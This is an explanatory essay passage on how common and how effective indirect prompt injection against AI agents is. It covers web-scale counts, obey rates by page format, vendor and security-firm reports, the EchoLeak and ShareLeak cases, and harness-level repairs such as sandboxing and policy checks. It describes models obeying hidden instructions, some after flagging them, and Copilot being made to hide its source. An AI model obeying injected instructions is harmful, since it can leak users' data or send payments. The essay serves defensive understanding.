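The most careful count of injections on web pages is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, since many came from tutorials or news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site owners had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Many were meant to confuse or identify the programs that collect web pages, and the most common template was just a request for random numbers. Only 220 were in visitors' comments and posts, the closest thing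 here to a stranger's email.

They then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models that had to summarise the page. Small models obeyed in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The form in which the model received the page also mattered:

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error |
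|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many errors in the last two rows happened because the page was too long for the model, so those low rates partly reflect models failing to do anything. The first two rows make a fairer comparison. The models obeyed more than three times as often when they received plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The harness chooses the format, so it can make the same model easier or harder to fool. But the models had no tools, and an instruction to print random numbers is a poor test of whether an agent would give up a payroll file.

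In April 2026, Google reported similar results from a search of the same kind of archive. It looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini classify the matches and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI readers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but didn't use the techniques researchers had published. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise may be from a small base.

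In March, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from its own monitoring of the web, including a page that asked agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In addition to the twelve, it described a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to get past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working advertisement reviewer. It rates the severity of a case by what the attacker wanted, because it has little evidence of which attacks worked, so a single line of hidden text asking an AI to delete its database counts as critical.

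Searches for stock phrases find clumsy attacks more easily than good ones. EchoLeak's email contained no such phrase, and it would have been in a private inbox, which none of these searches covered. The searches therefore give only a minimum count of attempts, and they probably underestimate how skilled the best attackers are.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* reports that, in prompts monitored by Check Point's products, detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts. The company reasons that indirect injection is probably growing, because longer payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in content. The headline on its promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, says that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold, but the company measured longer payloads, not indirect injections.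 A user can also paste in a long jailbreak, and a change in the detector or the customers could produce a rise too.

There is some evidence that criminals use indirect prompt injection. A Check Point Research bulletin from May describes phishing emails with invisible text meant to get them past AI mail filters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites trying to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. These reports describe attempts or preparations, and don't establish that an agent paid anyone or that a criminal tool has been used successfully against a victim.

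Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, Zscaler and Forcepoint all sell protection against such attacks, as did the discoverers of EchoLeak. That commercial interest matters less when the product's vendor has confirmed and patched a flaw than when a reported trend depends on how a company defines an attack. The lack of confirmed harm isn't very reassuring, because a victim might never learn of an attack like EchoLeak, whose instructions made Copilot hide its source.

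### Why the published failures are a biased sample

Ravia shows that a complete attack on Copilot was possible but gives no success rate, so GPT-4 might have followed the email every time or one time in twenty. The attack was also on a 2025 product whose model is now several generations old, so we can infer little from it about whether a current model would follow the same email.

These reports also don't show how many attacks training has stopped, because when a model ignores an injection, there is usually no flaw to disclose or patch to announce. If an agent's model resisted 999 attacks out of 1,000, the reports would usually cover only the one that worked. The refusals that OpenAI credits to its safety training, for example, would not appear in a list of vulnerabilities.

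Published attacks are also more likely to involve data theft, because a stolen file is clear evidence of an attack, while a slightly distorted summary is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Stealing data requires a way to send it out of the system, so every successful demonstration reveals a gap in the harness as well as any failure of the model. We should therefore expect published cases to involve the harness even if the model determines whether most injections succeed.

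### Why vendors repair the harness

The known repairs in these cases changed the harness. Microsoft reportedly restricted what Copilot reads, Salesforce added a confirmation step, and Anthropic limited the tasks that other extensions could request. The companies may have changed the harness because the fault was there, or just because it was easier to change than the model.

Changing a filter is often easier than retraining the model. Microsoft can alter a filter on its own servers, but Copilot's model came from OpenAI, and retraining a model can change its behaviour on any other task. Engineers can also replay an attack after changing a filter and confirm that it fails, whereas after retraining they could only show that it fails more often.

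Speed can't be the whole explanation, because some of these repairs were slow. EchoLeak took about four months from discovery to full repair, and ShareLeak took 52 days from report to patch. The forged click in Claude for Chrome still worked on 7 July, 47 days after Manifold reported it, although OffSeq says Anthropic had acknowledged the problem and was tracking it.

Fixes to a model are also less visible to the public than fixes to a product. A vulnerability record lists the product and the patch, whereas better training appears months later as a lower attack success rate in a system card, which doesn't mention the cases that prompted it. OpenAI controls both the model and the product, and it changed both after its own automated attacker hijacked the Atlas browser.

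The location of a repair is also weak evidence about the fault because blocking any step stops an attack, so a vendor can choose the most convenient one. It matters more how many other attacks need the same step. Removing one link notation stops EchoLeak and little else. Refusing to load any image from an address that the model wrote would stop every attack that relies on loading such an image, but it would make the product somewhat worse. A model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would have stopped EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ShareLeak, but no vendor can promise such a model, and it would not have stopped the forged clicks.

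The Hackread piece gives a good example of a broad repair. Its writer, Rilton Franzone, runs AI engineering at a legal research company. When one of the company's agents summarises a court filing, it can read only that document and has no open connection to the internet, so an instruction in the filing can't make it send data anywhere. This works because the task is narrow. Dana's assistant would be of little use if it could read only one message and never reply.

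For agents that must act, O'Reilly proposes that ordinary code check every proposed action against a written policy. In its example, an agent may pay invoices of up to $50,000 from approved suppliers, and a person must approve anything above $10,000. The code rejects an invoice for $1.2 million even if the agent has been fooled. But a false invoice for $9,000 from a dishonest approved supplier would pass every check, and only the model's judgement could stop the payment.
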